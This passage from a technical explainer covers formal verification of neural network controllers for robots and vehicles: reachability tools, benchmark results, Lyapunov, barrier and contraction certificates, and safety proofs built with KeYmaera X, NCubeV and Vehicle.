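The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, so they may overlap the unsafe states even when the robot can't reach those states. Tools therefore also search for individual runs that break the requirement. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, simulates random runs before it attempts a proof. Ordinary simulation contains numerical errors, so CORA recalculates any run that breaks the requirement with guaranteed bounds.

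### Why the bounds loosen

Suppose a robot at position x(k) moves by exactly the commanded amount u(k), so x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and its network computes u(k) = −0.5x(k). Each cycle halves the robot's distance from 0, so if it starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 one cycle later.

A tool that stores only a range for each quantity adds the range of x (−1 to 1) to the range of u (−0.5 to 0.5) and puts the new position between −1.5 and 1.5. The upper limit assumes that x = 1 and u = 0.5 occur together, but the network gives u = 0.5 only at x = −1. The calculated range grows by half in every cycle. After ten cycles it reaches about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

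The same problem arises inside a single formula when a variable appears more than once. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, give an example that amounts to comparing these two expressions:

- 2p(q + p(r + 0.5))
- 2pq + 2p²r + p²

The two expressions are equal for all values of p, q and r. Let p lie between 0.5 and 1, q between −2 and −1.5, and r between −1 and 1, and suppose a proof requires that the result is never positive. Calculating with ranges gives −5 to 0 for the first expression and −5.75 to 1.5 for the second, so the proof succeeds only with the first.

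Boxes also overestimate the set of states because of their shape. Suppose a robot's motion rotates this set by 45 degrees in each cycle without changing its size. An upright box around the rotated set is √2 times as wide as the previous box. Since each cycle starts from the previous box, the calculated set is 32 times too wide after ten cycles.

### Keeping the state and the command together

Better tools record how the command depends on the state. A zonotope describes a set as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. In the halving example, the position is z and the command is −0.5z, so their sum is 0.5z, which gives the correct range.

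No single linear formula matches a ReLU node exactly, so the tool adds a variable for the error. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is within 0.25 of 0.5z + 0.25, so the tool writes it as 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25z₂, where z₂ is a new variable between −1 and 1. The 0.5z term keeps the connection to the state.

If the formula for the whole command is accurate to within 0.1, the half-width of the calculated range follows r(k+1) = 0.5·r(k) + 0.1 and shrinks from 1 towards 0.2. This is the error recurrence again, with the tool's approximation error in place of the network's error.

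Other tools use more flexible sets, such as star sets. A star set resembles a zonotope, but its variables must also satisfy linear inequalities. When a tool splits a ReLU node into its active and inactive cases, it only needs to add an inequality to each, so it can compute a ReLU network's output set exactly. NNV uses star sets, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that NNV can also construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property.

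A Taylor model suits curved motion because it describes the state by a polynomial in the initial state plus a small range for the remaining error. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models of the robot with α,β-CROWN's linear bounds on the network. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the robot and zonotopes for the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of the shared variables.

### Twelve benchmarks

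ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify physical systems under computer control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the tools CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The table lists some benchmarks twice because they have more than one controller or requirement. "Refuted" means that a tool found a run that breaks the requirement.

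| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered (control cycles) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | All four tools verified it |
| Cart with a rotating weight, staying in a region | 4 | 20 s (20) | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified it |
| Cart with a rotating weight, reaching a region | 4 | 5 s (10) | All four verified both controllers |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s (50) | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified it |
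| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified it; immrax refuted it |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s (20) | CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified it |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 0.4 s (20) | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach refuted it |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20) | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach refuted it |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s (30) | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified it |
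| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | CORA and CROWN-Reach verified it |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s (30) | CORA and CROWN-Reach verified it |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s (30) | All four verified it |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | CORA verified it for a smaller initial set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | No tool verified it |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (VerticalCAS) | 3, plus the last advice | 10 s (10) | Depends on the descent rate |

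The double pendulum's "more robust" controller failed a stricter requirement than the one the other controller met, so these two results do not show which controller is better. immrax's result on attitude control is unclear because the results table reports a refutation but the text describes a proof.

The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Verifiers can analyse much larger networks in isolation, but in a closed loop they must pass the bounds through the network again in every cycle. The cart with a pole, for example, has only four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because of this high frequency. CORA succeeded after each initial range was reduced to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. A Segway that runs its control code every 5 milliseconds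 would need 2,000 cycles to cover the same time, although its nearly linear network should be easier to bound.

The quadrotor results depended heavily on the tool. CORA verified the controller in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach completed a proof only after shrinking six of the initial ranges to 1% of their width, which cut the set's volume to a trillionth of the original. Anyone reading that "the quadrotor controller is verified" therefore needs to know the initial set.

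Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of spacecraft docking to its speed limit, a nonlinear formula that rises with the distance between the two spacecraft. The initial set also leaves little room for error. At its nearest and fastest corner, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a slightly loose bound violates the requirement. With the initial speeds halved, JuliaReach verified the benchmark in seven seconds.

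Training can make a controller easier to verify. The robust navigation controller was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one.

The tools solved almost the same problems in 2026 as in 2025. The main improvement was speed. For example, JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40.

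The single pendulum shows that the result can depend on the timing model. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach model a controller that reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command until the next reading. In its current form, immrax models a command that changes continuously with the state. With a continuously changing command, the same network does not bring the same pendulum into its target range in time from one corner of the initial set.

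### Choices and deadlines

In VerticalCAS, a network advises the pilot every second to climb, descend or stay clear, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten seconds.

Suppose that the intruder is 129 feet below, the aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second, and the network advises a climb every second. The model offers the pilot accelerations of 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 feet per second squared. The benchmark's equations then give these separations for the two weaker choices:

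| Acceleration | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.05 | 110.5 ft | 100.1 ft | 97.7 ft |
| 9.39 | 111.2 ft | 102.8 ft | 103.8 ft |

The advice is the same in both rows, but the aircraft violates the limit only in the first. In the competition, CORA and CROWN-Reach likewise verified the system at this descent rate for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration and refuted it for one who always picks the worst. Both pilots are safe at 19.5 feet per second, and neither is safe at 25.5.

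A pilot may also change between accelerations. If the pilot picks one of three each second, there are 59,049 possible sequences in ten seconds. If the robot model is piecewise linear, like the network, a solver can search all of them at once. Researchers write each cycle as linear constraints, with yes-or-no variables for the ReLU cases and the pilot's choices, and the solver looks for a sequence that breaks the requirement within k cycles. Its answer is exact, apart from numerical error. The computation needed grows quickly with k, so the method is best at finding failures that occur early.

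Requirements on a robot's behaviour over time can be more complicated than "stay safe". Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so it can express rules such as "whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually reaches the charger". *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers verification of any LTL requirement for several networks that act in the same uncertain environment. These networks may have memory, unlike the York group's.

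Properties without a deadline are much harder to verify. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* proves that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. This is because a state variable with unlimited precision can store any amount of data, so a loop of a ReLU network and a simple environment can imitate any computer program, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. A proof may still exist for a particular robot, and the paper's methods can settle some properties without a deadline by examining finite runs.

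### Proofs for unlimited time

An invariant is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. In the halving example with a command error of up to 0.1, a robot that starts a cycle between −1 and 1 ends it between −0.6 and 0.6. This is still between −1 and 1, so the same calculation applies to every later cycle, and the robot never leaves that range.

For most robots, a simple box is not an invariant. A Lyapunov function V helps to find a better shape. It gives each state a number, similar to an energy, that falls as the robot approaches the desired state x*. If g(x) is the state one cycle after x, the conditions are

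- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state;
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1.

In the exact halving example, V(x) = x² works because each cycle reduces V to a quarter of its value, which gives κ = 0.75. The states with V below some number ρ then form an invariant, and every robot that starts there approaches x*.

The second condition only has to hold inside the invariant, but that set can have a curved boundary and α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Li and colleagues solve this by choosing a box B around the invariant and having the verifier prove that every state x in B meets at least one of two conditions:

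- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the invariant and nothing is required of it; or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and g(x) is still in B.

Requiring V to fall everywhere in the box is simpler, but it usually fails in the corners, even when the invariant is sound. The refined conditions can still be hard to prove. In VNN-COMP 2026, only two tools fully solved the quadrotor stability queries, which are of this type.

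Verification is also difficult near x*, where both sides of the inequality approach zero and any looseness in the bounds matters. One of the programs that Li and colleagues print accepts V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)·V(x) < 0.000001, with κ = 0.1. This is the earlier recurrence with a = 0.9, and the tolerance of 0.000001 means that V may settle anywhere below 0.00001 instead of reaching zero.

Disturbances such as gusts of wind add a term of the same kind. Li and colleagues require that

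V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w),

where w is the disturbance and ψ(w) is at most a known number v. If v/κ ≤ ρ and the next state always stays in the box, a robot that starts in the box with V ≤ ρ keeps V ≤ ρ forever.

This theorem lets an engineer use the per-cycle contract in a safety proof for the whole robot. A network that conforms to AnglePID with tolerance ε behaves like AnglePID with a disturbance of at most ε in its command. If the engineer proves the theorem's condition for AnglePID under every disturbance up to that size, the proof covers every conforming network. After retraining, the engineer has to repeat only the conformance proof. For the robot with a = 0.9, choosing V(x) = |x| gives κ = 0.1 and v = 0.085, so the limit v/κ is again 0.85.

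In continuous time, V must instead fall at a rate of at least κ·V at every state where V is between two levels, c₁ and c₂. The motion must also not point out of the box wherever the region V ≤ c₂ meets the edge of the box. Any robot that starts in the box with V ≤ c₂ then reaches the smaller region V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. The rate of change of V depends on the slope of V, so α,β-CROWN includes the slope calculation in the function it analyses and bounds both together.

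### Staying safe without settling down

Many robots only have to avoid certain states and have no single state to return to. A barrier certificate is a function h that is zero or positive in a safe region and negative outside it. In continuous time, the condition for every state with h(x) ≥ 0 is

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h(x),

for some positive constant α.

Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and α is 0.5 per second. The robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away, at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away, and not at all when it is at the wall. The condition therefore keeps the robot from crossing the wall but still lets it move elsewhere. The verifier checks that every state in a surrounding box either has h(x) < 0 or meets the condition.

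A control barrier function gives a weaker result because it only requires that some command within the motors' limits would meet the condition. Li and colleagues show how to check this by trying the extreme commands, provided the motion depends linearly on the command. Such a proof shows that a safe command exists in every state, but not that the network chooses one, so a contract for a particular network must check the condition using that network's own commands.

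### Training a controller with its certificate

Li and colleagues describe two ways to train the controller and the certificate together. One of them, counterexample-guided synthesis, searches for states that break the condition, adds them to the training data, and trains again. It usually needs a carefully chosen starting point, and the finished network may still be difficult to verify.

Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss. The training program divides the region into boxes and calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the safety margin in each. If a box's bound is negative, the size of the shortfall is added to the loss as a penalty. For example, two boxes with lower bounds of 0.2 and −0.3 have penalties of 0 and 0.3, which average 0.15. If training cannot bring a box's bound up to zero, the program splits the box to get tighter bounds.

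Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one from counterexample-guided training. They give no other performance comparison, so this is weak evidence about other robots.

A certificate that satisfies the conditions is valid however it was produced, so we don't need to trust the training process. The verifier can confirm in a final check that the certificate satisfies the conditions.

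### Trajectories that approach each other

A robot that follows a changing path needs a different kind of guarantee. A closed loop is contracting if any two of its trajectories move closer together over time. If one of them is the planned path, the robot converges to it. The distance between trajectories is usually measured with a metric that weights some directions more than others.

Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller and a metric together for a quadrotor with ten state variables: three positions, three speeds, the thrust and three angles. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 nodes. The region covers positions up to 10 units from the centre along each axis, speeds up to 5, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. Training started on a region 1% as wide and enlarged it whenever the certificate was complete. The whole process took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

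The contraction condition applies to a 10 × 10 matrix that changes with the state, and the bounds give a range for each of its 100 entries. Checking every combination of minimum and maximum values would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests. A theorem about such matrices reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, with no loss of exactness.

The certified rate is 0.1 per second, so the weighted distance halves about every seven seconds. Because of the weighting, the ordinary distance can first grow by a factor of up to about seven. The quadrotor is therefore guaranteed to be closer to its path than it was at the start only after about 20 seconds.

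The certificate also applies only while a large enough tube around the planned path lies inside the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple test for this. For a hovering quadrotor, the limits on roll and pitch mean the test covers only starting states within about 0.055 of the plan, or under 6 centimetres in position if lengths are in metres. The true range may be larger, but it is hard to calculate.

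In simulation, the quadrotor did much better than this guarantee requires. From 100 random starting states throughout the region, it converged to a knot-shaped path. Some runs left the region on the way and came back. The certificate does not rule out such exits or cover what happens during them. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave for future work a proof that the region is an invariant and limits on the motor commands. The discrete-time contraction method that Li and colleagues describe addresses the missing invariance proof, because it requires an invariant first.

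### The results as contracts

Each of these results can be written as a contract whose assumptions include the robot's physics. For the adaptive cruise controller, with events for sensor readings and acceleration commands, it could be:

- **Precondition:** the readings are ones that the model of the two cars can produce, from a starting state in the initial set and with the commands in the trace.
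- **Pericondition:** in each of the first 50 cycles, the distance to the car in front is at least 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed, and the controller does not refuse the next event.
- **Postcondition:** false, because the controller never terminates.

The contract is slightly weaker than the original result, which also covers the time between readings. The contract guarantees a safe distance for only the first 50 cycles, although the controller keeps running after that.

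The other methods lead to different assumptions and guarantees:

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The inputs are in range | Each command is within ε of the reference command |
| Reachability | The robot starts in the initial set and follows the model | It meets the requirement until the time limit |
| Lyapunov function, discrete time | It starts in the invariant, and g(x) is its exact next state | It is in the invariant at every reading and approaches x* |
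| Lyapunov function with disturbances | It starts in the invariant, and every disturbance is within the limit | It is in the invariant at every reading |
| Barrier certificate | It starts with h ≥ 0, and the command changes continuously with the state | h never becomes negative |
| Contraction | The planned path has a tube inside the region, and the motors can carry out every command | The weighted distance to the path shrinks at the certified rate |

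A robot like the Segway updates its commands at intervals, so a continuous-time certificate doesn't directly apply to it, because the command is slightly out of date between readings. A discrete-time certificate fits better but doesn't cover the motion between readings. An engineer would have to add a bound on how far the vehicle can move in those 5 milliseconds.

The standard forms of these proofs also assume that the network receives the robot's true state, but a real network receives sensor readings. An engineer can treat sensor error as another disturbance. In the halving example, an error of up to 0.1 in the reading changes the command by up to 0.05, so the robot may settle up to 0.1 away from its target.

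The hardest assumption to justify is that the robot follows the model. The single pendulum benchmark sets gravity to 1 and friction to 0, and the airplane benchmark gives the aircraft a mass of 1. These values are fine for comparing tools, but a contract for a real vehicle needs measured values with a margin for error. The margin must cover changes such as a heavier rider or a worn tyre. A verifier cannot supply this margin because it checks only the model it is given.

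## Can the network's contract be derived from a proof about the robot?

A network's contract can come from a safety proof about the robot if engineers work in the opposite order. They first prove that the robot is safe with any controller whose outputs obey a certain condition. That condition becomes the network's contract, and a verifier checks the trained network against it. In 2026 Daggitt and colleagues wrote this method as two separate proofs about a network N and a condition ψ:

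1. ψ(N) holds, so the network meets the condition.
2. For every function f, if ψ(f) holds, then the robot with f as its controller is safe.

The second proof does not depend on the network's weights, so engineers can finish it before training and keep it after retraining. It also does not need a reference controller, because the condition comes from the robot's physics.

### Robots as hybrid programs

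Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, build the second proof in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In dL, a hybrid program describes the robot and its software together. It has the following parts, in which x' is the rate of change of x, not its final value as in a design:

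| Hybrid program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| x := * | Set x to any number |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
| x' = f(x) & Q | Let x change at the rate f(x) while Q stays true |
| α ; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Run α any number of times |

The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α. Because a loop can stop after any number of rounds and motion can stop at any moment, a proof of [α]φ for a looping program shows that φ holds at every moment, however long the robot runs. Engineers build such proofs in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for dL.

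Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a very small example. A car's position p must stay above 0. The controller chooses the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. Its program is

v := * ; ?(p + Tv > 0).

If p is 3 and T is 0.5, the controller may choose any velocity above −6. The car will still be at a positive position when the controller next runs, so the same argument applies again. The program doesn't specify which of these velocities to choose. Researchers call such a program a control envelope, and one proof about the envelope covers every controller that stays within it.

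### Which commands may a braking car give?

Teuber and colleagues' main example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another that drives at a constant speed. Let d be the gap between the cars, s the speed at which the gap is closing, and a the acceleration that the network commands. Full braking is a = −B, and the network gives a command at least every T seconds. (The formulas in the paper change the sign of the acceleration partway through. The version here uses one sign throughout.)

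Under full braking, the gap shrinks by another s²/(2B) before it stops closing. The car can therefore avoid a crash only if

s² ≤ 2Bd.

This inequality, together with d > 0, is the invariant. A command is safe if the invariant still holds when the network next runs. If the car follows the command a for T seconds, the closing speed becomes s + aT and the gap becomes d − sT − aT²/2. The condition on the command is therefore

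(s + aT)² < 2B(d − sT − aT²/2).

Full braking is always allowed as well, even when it only just avoids a crash.

Suppose that the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, full braking is 5 metres per second squared, the engine's limit is 3, and T is 0.5 seconds. The condition then gives these limits:

| Gap | Commands the network may give |
|---|---|
| 9 m | None is safe, because stopping takes 10 m |
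| 10 m | Full braking only |
| 12 m | Braking of at least 2.85 m/s² |
| 15 m | Any braking |
| 16 m | Braking, or acceleration of up to 0.87 m/s² |
| 20 m | Any command |

Suppose that, at this closing speed, a network computes a = d − 15. It passes at gaps of 11, 12, 13 and 14 metres, but at 16 metres it commands an acceleration of 1, which is above the limit. Half a second later, the closing speed is 10.5 and the gap is 10.875 metres. Stopping now takes 11.025 metres, so even full braking cannot prevent a crash. A test that looks only for collisions in the next half second would miss the mistake, because the crash comes later.

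We also need to rule out a crash between two decisions. The margin in the inequality never grows while the gap is closing, so if the gap closes for the whole period, it is enough to check the end. If the gap stops closing earlier, that check can miss a crash. For example, suppose T = 2 seconds, the gap is 1.9 metres, the closing speed is 4 m/s and the braking command is 4 m/s². After two seconds the gap is 1.9 metres again and the inequality holds, but after one second the calculated gap was −0.1 metres. Teuber and colleagues' condition therefore adds a clause requiring s² < 2|a|d in such cases.

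### From the envelope to a design

ModelPlex, a method based on dL's proof rules, turns a control envelope into an arithmetic formula about the values before and after the controller runs. The formula is true exactly when the envelope allows that change. Engineers can use it to check a controller while it runs, but Teuber and colleagues use it as a specification for the network. For the braking example, the resulting contract is a design in which a' is the network's output:

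d > 0 ∧ s² ≤ 2Bd ⊢ a' = −B ∨ (−B ≤ a' ≤ A ∧ safe(a')).

Here A is the largest acceleration, and safe(a') stands for the inequality and the extra clause. The precondition is the invariant from the robot's safety proof, and the postcondition is the ModelPlex formula. Teuber and colleagues prove that if the usual query P ∧ ¬Q has no solution, the robot with the network is as safe as the robot with the envelope, for unlimited time.

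The network's own commands keep its inputs within the range the precondition requires, whereas in the earlier examples another component had to do this. Each safe command leaves the car in a state from which the next one can also be safe, so only the first state needs a separate check.

This design also provides a justified range of acceptable outputs, which AnglePID's formula could not. The range is wide when the cars are far apart and narrows to a single command at the last moment. But the contract covers only safety. A network that always applies full braking satisfies it, so engineers still have to train and test for comfort, speed and fuel use.

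### Checking a condition with curves

The braking condition contains squares and products of the inputs and outputs, while the standard format for verifier queries allowed only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a tool, NCubeV, that bridges this difference in three steps:

1. It encloses each curved boundary between straight-line segments.
2. It divides the problem into linear queries, arranged so that no two cover the same inputs, and passes them to an ordinary verifier, nnenum.
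3. When nnenum reports a possible counterexample, NCubeV checks it against the original curved condition. The network is linear near that input, so this exact check involves only a few variables.

The second step keeps the number of queries manageable. For one aircraft problem, simply expanding the condition could have produced 39 trillion combinations, but NCubeV needed about 19,000 queries. The third step makes the method complete for ReLU networks, meaning it reports a network as unsafe only if a real counterexample exists.

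| Case | Hidden layers | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 layers of 64 nodes | 87 s | Unsafe for about 3% of inputs |
| Cruise control, retrained | 4 layers of 64 nodes | 124 s | Safe except at very small gaps |
| Collision avoidance after "do not climb" | 6 layers of 45 nodes | 21 min | Safe |
| Collision avoidance after "do not descend" | 6 layers of 45 nodes | 17 min | Safe |
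| Collision avoidance after six other instructions | 6 layers of 45 nodes | 3.7–5.5 h each | Unsafe |
| Zeppelin in turbulent wind | Not stated | 4.1 h | Unsafe |

The first cruise controller made a mistake at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25, which led to a crash in simulation. The example sets B to 100, so full braking would have needed only 3.125 units of distance. NCubeV lists all the regions of unsafe inputs rather than a single counterexample. Teuber and colleagues retrained the controller twice, starting about 13% of the training runs inside these regions. The only remaining unsafe region had gaps of at most 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over.

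The collision avoidance results cover an intruder in level flight and any starting state within the invariant. After some instructions to climb or descend, the networks gave advice that could cause a near collision. In one case, a network advised a climb and then reversed the advice, and the aircraft came too close six seconds later. NCubeV found between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions in each of the six unsafe cases. The two safe results don't carry over to an intruder that is climbing or descending, because a partial search found counterexamples there.

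The Zeppelin controller had flown for 30,000 time steps without a crash. Its training and testing used random gusts, and the sequences of gusts that make it fail are very unlikely to occur by chance. The verifier found them because the contract covers every sequence of gusts within the limits.

Teuber and colleagues also tried four reachability analysis tools on the retrained cruise controller's problem, using only 0.009% of the states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and the other three reached no result. These were 2022 versions, and the tools have improved since. They also solve a different problem, because they need no invariant. When engineers already have an invariant, checking one decision takes much less computation than following many decisions.

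### Traffic that can brake

Assuming that the car in front drives at a constant speed is convenient but dangerous. In their study of highway driving, Prebet and colleagues instead let that car brake or accelerate at any time within fixed limits. The braking strength of the car controlled by the network may also vary, but it never falls below a guaranteed minimum.

The invariant now compares the places where the two cars would stop. Suppose that both drive at 30 metres per second, the rear car can always brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the front car may brake at 8. The rear car then needs 90 metres to stop and the front car only 56.25, so the gap must be more than 33.75 metres. In the simpler model any gap would have been enough, because the closing speed is zero.

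The proof in KeYmaera X holds for all values of the constants that meet a few basic requirements, so an engineer with different brakes or a different decision time can insert the new numbers without repeating the proof. Applying this proof to the network took two more steps. The network chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating by giving each a score, so Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller with three scores refines the original envelope. They also proved that the ModelPlex formula, which contains clocks and accelerations that the network does not receive, is equivalent to a simpler formula without these variables if the surrounding software works correctly.

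The networks supplied with the case study did not match its written description. The description defines "brake" as slowing down, but in the simulator the command lowered a target speed by one step. A car driving at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network with direct commands, and NCubeV found it unsafe after 3.6 hours. In the simulator's default setting, 538 of the examples they examined ended in a crash. An improved network also failed, with 4,852 such examples. These counterexample counts are not crash rates, so they don't show which network drives better.

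### Steering in a crosswind

Vehicle, the specification language that already appeared as a link between Marabou and several proof assistants, supports the same order of work. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, demonstrate it on a car that drives along a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. In each time step the wind can change by at most 1, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and its output is added to the car's sideways velocity. Its contract is the one given earlier as an example of an explicit operating range:

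|x| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |y| ≤ 3.25 ⊢ |out' − (y − 2x)| < 1.25.

The formula y − 2x comes from the velocity change needed to bring the car back to the middle of the road. Suppose the car moved from p₀ to p₁ in the last step, measured from the middle. With the same velocity and wind, it would move by the same amount again and reach 2p₁ − p₀. The controller therefore has to change the velocity by p₀ − 2p₁, and y − 2x is its best estimate of that number.

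The next position can differ from the middle for four reasons:

- The error in the current reading counts twice, which adds up to 0.5.
- The error in the previous reading adds up to 0.25.
- The network's deviation from the formula adds less than 1.25.
- The change in the wind adds up to 1.

The total is less than 3, so the car is still on the road. Its next reading is then within 3.25, so the contract's precondition holds again. If the car starts at rest in the middle, with no wind, the argument can be repeated for any number of steps, which is how a condition on one step supports a proof about the whole drive.

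The network's tolerance of 1.25 is what remains in the sum after subtracting the effects of the wind and the sensor error. If the sensor error could reach 0.5, the readings would take up 1.5 and the tolerance would have to shrink to 0.5. An engineer can therefore use the sum to decide between buying a better sensor and making the network more accurate.

### One specification for three tools

The contract above uses metres, but the network receives inputs rescaled from [−4, 4] to [0, 1]. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting a proof in physical units with a proof about scaled numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes Vehicle as the only existing attempt to close this gap with a programming language.

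An engineer writes the contract and the scaling once, and Vehicle translates them for three purposes.

To verify the contract, Vehicle first rewrites it in the network's units. The limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. With scaled inputs x₀ and x₁, Marabou then searches for a case in which out + 16x₀ − 8x₁ is at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. These numbers are hard to relate to the road, and a person converting them by hand could easily make a mistake. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

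For training, Vehicle turns the contract into a penalty that measures how far an output is from satisfying it. In the simplest version, an output that differs from y − 2x by 2 gets a penalty of 0.75, and one within the tolerance gets none. Training reduces the average penalty but does not guarantee that the network meets the contract on every input, so the network still needs verification.

When Vehicle exports the contract to Agda or Rocq, it also records a fingerprint of the verified network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proof fails until Marabou has checked the new network. Exports to Isabelle and Imandra lack this protection, so engineers must check for themselves that they are using the verified file.

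Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations for training and verification agree with the original specification. The 2026 paper covers the translation to proof assistants with a short pen-and-paper proof that assumes Vehicle's type checker is correct.

### Doses instead of steering commands

By 2026 the crosswind proof existed in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra. Supporting each proof assistant took fewer than 1,000 lines of new code in Vehicle, compared with about 60,000 lines for training and verification. In Isabelle, the network's contract is an assumption of the theorem rather than a global axiom. If a checked certificate later shows that a particular network meets the contract, Isabelle can apply the theorem directly to that network.

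The crosswind model moves in steps, so Daggitt and colleagues added an example with continuous change. A network doses the antibiotic vancomycin based on the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The contract requires that

current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ safe limit.

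With the rates in the example, a dose peaks at about 32% of the concentration it would cause if the body absorbed it all at once and removed none. If the current concentration is 12 and the limit is 20, the new dose may add a peak of at most 8. The system also has to wait until each peak has passed before it gives the next dose. The earlier doses are then all declining, so the sum in the contract is an upper bound on the concentration until the next decision.

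The proof for any number of doses takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq and uses existing libraries for derivatives and for reliable bounds on exponential functions. Daggitt and colleagues trained the network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, with Vehicle's penalty and then verified it with Marabou. Their case study is about a medical device, but the same kind of argument would work for a robot whose motion has a known formula.

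Vehicle cannot yet handle the braking car, because Marabou accepts only linear conditions. Vehicle's language can express nonlinear conditions, but the verifiers that support them do not use the file format Vehicle needs. NCubeV can check nonlinear conditions, but its users must combine its result with the KeYmaera X proof by hand. Teuber also worked on the Isabelle part of Vehicle, so the two lines of work may well merge.

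### Who writes the proof about the robot?

Proving that the robot is safe with every allowed controller takes the most work in this approach. Someone has to find an invariant and a condition for each action, and a poor choice makes the contract needlessly strict. If the braking example allowed coasting only at gaps above 30 metres, the proof would still succeed, but many good networks would fail to meet the contract.

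Software can do part of this work. *CESAR* (2023) calculates the conditions automatically for some systems. In its example of a train that must stop before the end of the track, it finds how much track must remain ahead for the train to be allowed to accelerate.

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, use a language model for harder cases. GPT-5 suggests proof steps, KeYmaera X tries them, and the model summarises what went wrong before its next attempt. They tested the method on five problems, including a train with air brakes and a nuclear plant's coolant system. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none. The language model solved two when it received a full list of its earlier attempts and all five when it worked from summaries. They allowed it up to eight runs and 24 dollars per problem, while the coolant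 proof had taken a human expert three days. For four of the five problems, a similar process also found the conditions a controller must obey.

KeYmaera X checks each proof, but a person still has to check that the model of the robot is right and that the theorem is the one they wanted.

### Messages, motion, or both

The York group's contracts and the two approaches in this section describe different parts of a robot.

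| | York contracts | dL and ModelPlex | Vehicle and a proof assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the network's contract | A reference controller | A safety proof | A safety proof |
| Messages between components | Yes | No | Only if engineers model them |
| Continuous motion | No | Yes | Yes, if the proof assistant has the mathematics |
| Time between decisions | No | Yes | Yes, if the model includes it |
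| Conditions on the network | Closeness to the reference controller | Polynomial | Linear |

A hybrid program represents the controller as a single step that reads the state and sets the command. It contains no events or refusal sets, so it cannot describe a component that waits for a message that never comes. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies dL to one component of the Autoware driving software, and its motion model likewise assumes the command stays constant between decisions.

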